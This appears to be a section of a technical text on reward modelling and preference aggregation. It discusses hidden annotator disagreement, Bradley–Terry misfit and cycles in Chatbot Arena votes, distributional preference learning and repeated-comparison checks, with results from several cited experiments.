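In an early experiment from 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model, as a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained one version on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They then used each version to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

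| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with human helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful response in 47 pairs, compared with 7 for the model trained only on harmlessness. A harmful answer often looks more helpful than a refusal, so the helpfulness labels raise its score. The experiment shows that a reward model learns a compromise between labeling instructions when its input doesn't identify which one applied. It doesn't test the Borda theorem, because averaging the two objectives' utilities could also have produced an intermediate result.

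The researchers also had to hide the context themselves. In the original data, most prompts in the helpfulness part were harmless requests, while most in the harmlessness part were written to elicit harmful answers. A model trained on this mixture could infer from the prompt which objective applied and scored responses accordingly. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 labelled for the same objective as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The 25.1% therefore applies to an artificial mixture, not to the original dataset.

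### Simulated annotators on a newer model

Shirali and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025 with Llama-3-8B, using about 161,000 response pairs from the same dataset for training and 17,000 for testing. They discarded the original labels and simulated three equally common types of annotator, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. Because they chose the utilities, they knew every response's average utility.

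When a randomly chosen type labelled each pair, an ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of the test pairs in the order of average utility. The researchers also sampled an answer from each of the three types, resampled until all three agreed, and trained on the agreed answer. The odds that three people agree on a rather than b are the product of their individual odds, so the log-odds of an agreed label are three times the average utility gap. Training on these labels raised the figure to 93.9% and improved it in each of the five training runs. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

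Ignoring disagreement therefore lost about four percentage points here, and most pairs were still ordered correctly. But utilities that depend only on length are much simpler than real preferences, so the loss may differ for real annotators.

### Cycles in chatbot votes

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* looks for misfit in 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to a prompt. The analysis drops ties, which make up 31% of the votes, and keeps pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group has 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which gives 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops to check.

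The analysis converts each pair's win rate to log-odds and uses weighted least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit those log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic part, which no set of scores can represent. It accounts for 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares of the log-odds.

Sampling noise would produce a cyclic part even if a single Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. To measure this effect, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* simulates the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, keeping the number of votes on each pair unchanged. The cyclic share averages 2.5% across these simulations and reaches the observed value in only 0.8% of them. A likelihood-ratio test gives nearly the same result.

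The misfit is real but small. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 70.6, and noise alone would give about 43. Dividing the excess by twice the number of votes gives a misfit of 0.0009 nats, or 0.0013 bits, per comparison. This is equivalent to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate between two evenly matched models. The misfit in the running example is more than a hundred times as large.

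The result also depends somewhat on analysis choices. It remains significant with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, the p-value rises to 0.06, and the excess is no longer significant once the analysis also includes pairs with few votes.

Cycles alone are not enough to tell whether the cause is taste, attention or the mix of tasks. Suppose everyone agrees about every answer, but 60% of prompts are coding tasks on which three models rank A, B, C, and 40% are essays on which they rank B, C, A. The votes would be identical to those in the running example, where the cause is taste. The paper attributes the cycles to limited attention, which fits with the excess being largest on coding prompts, where judging an answer may take the most effort. But that subset is small and the evidence from it is weak (p = 0.088), and the paper acknowledges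 that pooling people and prompts could also produce cycles.

Gölz and colleagues describe a Chatbot Arena leaderboard as effectively a ranking by Borda score. The description is exact only if all the models face the same distribution of opponents. Only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among these 32 models entered the analysis.

### Party differences in survey answers

In the Pew Research Center question about electric vehicles, the Borda winner depends on the comparison design, and the Borda and average-utility rankings differ. Among respondents, 45% leaned Republican, 48% Democratic and 7% neither way. Under equal sampling, "not too likely" has the highest Borda score, although it is the second or third choice in each group, while "not at all likely" has the highest average utility.

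Respondents picked one answer from a list, so the researchers inferred utilities with the Luce–Shepard model, in which the share of a group that picks an answer is proportional to the exponential of the group's utility for it. If 40% of a group pick one answer and 10% pick another, the utility gap is log 4, or about 1.39.

This assumption treats all Republicans as sharing one utility function and any differences among them as noise, the same simplification that causes trouble for the whole population. It also makes the average-utility ranking sensitive to rare answers. If the share of a group picking an answer falls from 2% to 1%, the group's utility for that answer falls by 0.69, as much as if the share had fallen from 40% to 20%. Also, someone who says they are unlikely to buy an electric car is describing their own plans rather than voting for what others should be offered.

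Shirali and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. In 306 questions (20%), some other distribution of opponents would change the Borda ranking, including 136 where it would change the winner. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The Borda and average-utility rankings agreed on most questions, perhaps because the parties often gave similar answers. The electric-vehicle question is therefore unusual but not unique.

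### Loop sums and residuals

A developer with pooled comparisons can first check whether any single set of scores fits them. If one does, the log-odds around every loop add up to zero, by the cycle-sum theorem. For three evenly matched pairs with n votes each, the standard error of the loop sum is about √(12/n). With 100 votes per pair this is 0.35, so testing one triangle reliably detects only a large violation. Testing all the loops together, as in the Chatbot Arena analysis, is more powerful and avoids picking out the few loops that look significant by chance.

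Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop such tests for cardinal comparisons, which record the size of a difference as well as its direction. With a fixed number of options, their tests detect cycles much more reliably than the classical Kendall–Smith test. Singh and Davidov also report substantial, previously unrecognised intransitivity in real datasets.

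Residuals, the differences between observed and fitted win rates, can help locate the misfit. If most of the large residuals involve one option, people may be judging that option by a different standard. With only three options and equal sampling, however, residuals can't identify the source, because the win equations force all three residuals to be the same size, as in the running example.

These checks need loops of comparisons, and many reward datasets have none. HH-RLHF has only two responses per conversation, so an unrestricted fit matches every pair whatever the annotators prefer. The Chatbot Arena analysis has loops because it treats each model as one option across all prompts, so the mix of tasks can also affect its result.

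### Refitting with other weights or other people

If a single Bradley–Terry model is right, reweighting the pairs doesn't change the limiting scores. A developer can therefore refit the model with different weights and see whether the scores move by more than sampling error would explain. In the running example, enough extra weight on the comparison of A and B puts A first.

When the data cover every pair, we can also find out whether any distribution of opponents would reverse two options, without refitting. The difference between their Borda scores is

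Borda(a) − Borda(b) = Σ D(c) [P(a over c) − P(b over c)],

where c runs over all the options, including a and b. If every bracket has the same sign, no choice of D can reverse the order. For B and C in the running example, the brackets are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so B always stays ahead. For A and B the signs differ, which is why their order depends on how often C appears.

Fitting separate models to different groups of annotators tests for disagreement more directly. In Bradley and Terry's pork data, this was the only check that revealed the conflict between the judges. But the developer has to choose a grouping that matches the disagreement. If Republicans and Democrats each split evenly over a question, separate fits by party will look the same as the pooled fit.

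When the data don't record which group each person belongs to, researchers can try to infer the groups with a model. *MiCRo* (2025) treats the group as a hidden variable and fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, with mixture weights that depend on the prompt. If each person gives only one anonymous answer, the data are still only pooled choices, so the groups the model finds depend partly on its assumptions.

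### Distributional preference learning

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one score. In the simpler version, response a has a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and variance v(a), and the model predicts

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b)) ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The means and variances are those that make the recorded choices most probable. A second version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for ten evenly spaced utility values.

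In the running example, the first version can match the pooled probabilities as closely as we like. If A has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, and B and C have means of 0.01 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.001, the predicted probabilities are 0.595 for A over B, 0.599 for A over C and almost exactly 1 for B over C. A's large variance correctly marks it as the option that divides people. A also has the highest mean, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first.

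To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers use a measure of explained variance,

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances).

A low value means that much of the variation in utility comes from something the model doesn't receive as input. They calculated this value for the data from their 2023 experiment.

| Training labels | r², normal version | r², ten-value version |
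|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions report a lower r² for the mixed labels, so the measure can detect the hidden objective. But an r² of 0.53 is the result for the mixed labels in one version and for the harmlessness labels alone in the other, so no fixed threshold separates mixed from unmixed data. To interpret r², a developer would need a comparable dataset with known labels. Ordinary noise in people's choices also lowers r².

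The variances can make a reward model more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the first percentile of each distribution instead of the mean, the normal version preferred harmful responses 20.3% of the time, down from 30.5%, and the ten-value version 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%. The ordinary combined model preferred them 25.1% of the time. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points in the normal version and didn't change in the other. This worked because the two objectives conflicted on the harmful responses. The rule would also penalise any other response that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs.

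### A perfect fit that describes nobody

Some disagreement cannot be detected from pooled comparisons. The table compares a population in which everyone is indifferent between a and b with one in which half the people have a utility gap of 4 in favour of a and the other half have a gap of 4 in favour of b.

| Quantity | Everyone indifferent | Half at +4, half at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled probability of choosing a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
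| Fitted gap | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from misfit | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted gaps if we know who belongs to which half | 0 and 0 | +4 and −4 |
| Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | 50% | 96% |

A single score fits both populations perfectly. In the second, it predicts that each person is equally likely to choose either option, although everyone chooses their favourite 98% of the time. If the two halves have exactly opposite utilities, as in the earlier three-item example, neither adding options nor reweighting the comparisons helps. Distributional preference learning can't tell conflict from indifference either, because it gives all the options the same mean, and any variance fits equally well if all the options share it.

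### Asking the same person again

The last row of the table suggests a better check, which is to ask some people the same question twice. Let p be a person's probability of choosing a, and m its average over the population. The chance that a random person chooses a both times is the average of p², so subtracting m² gives Var(p), the variance between people. If each person's two answers have independent noise, the correlation between them is

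Var(p) / (m(1 − m)).

One minus this correlation is the slope from the attenuation identity, which is how much the fitted gap rises when everyone's gap rises by 1. For the two opposed halves, the correlation is 0.93 and the slope is 0.07. Researchers could therefore use a small set of repeated questions to measure attenuation near the current gap without knowing the types. If people remember their first answer, the correlation will be too high and the estimated attenuation too strong.

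Repeated questions also reveal when apparent disagreement is partly annotators' inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the scores that the same annotator gave two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 such pairs. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the scores differed by that much in 35.7% of 673 pairs. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of prompts behind it differed in ways that justified different ratings. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

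Consistency checks don't detect differences in how annotators interpret a term. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews, or statistical tests of whether groups interpret the same item differently. The distinction matters because clearer instructions can fix a difference in interpretation but not a difference in values.

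Response times might also help distinguish disagreement from indifference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* examines a task in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. If preferences behave similarly, people in two opposed camps should answer quickly and indifferent people slowly. But people may also be slow when an important difference is hard to see, and judging angles is very different from judging chatbot responses.

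Detecting that people disagree takes fewer repeated comparisons than finding which option has the higher average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each person must compare the same two options on the same task. The obvious method estimates each person's utility gap between the options, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results. This method is biased because estimates for people at the cap can only err downwards. The number of repeats it needs grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect.

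One of their better methods gives a person with W wins for a and L wins for b the score H(W) − H(L), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. For d answers, the expected score is the sum of the first d terms of an exact series for the log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with d, so the number of repeats needed grows only as log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A randomised version has the same upper limit but averages only a constant number of repeats per person.

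When each person answers only once or twice, the expected score is a multiple of 2p − 1, so its average across people depends only on the pooled probability and adds nothing to an ordinary fit. More answers help, but very strong preferences require many. In the earlier example, where 80% of people have a gap of 1 in favour of a and 20% have a gap of 10 in favour of b, the average score does not favour b, the correct answer, until each person has answered 31 times. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all prompts and models.
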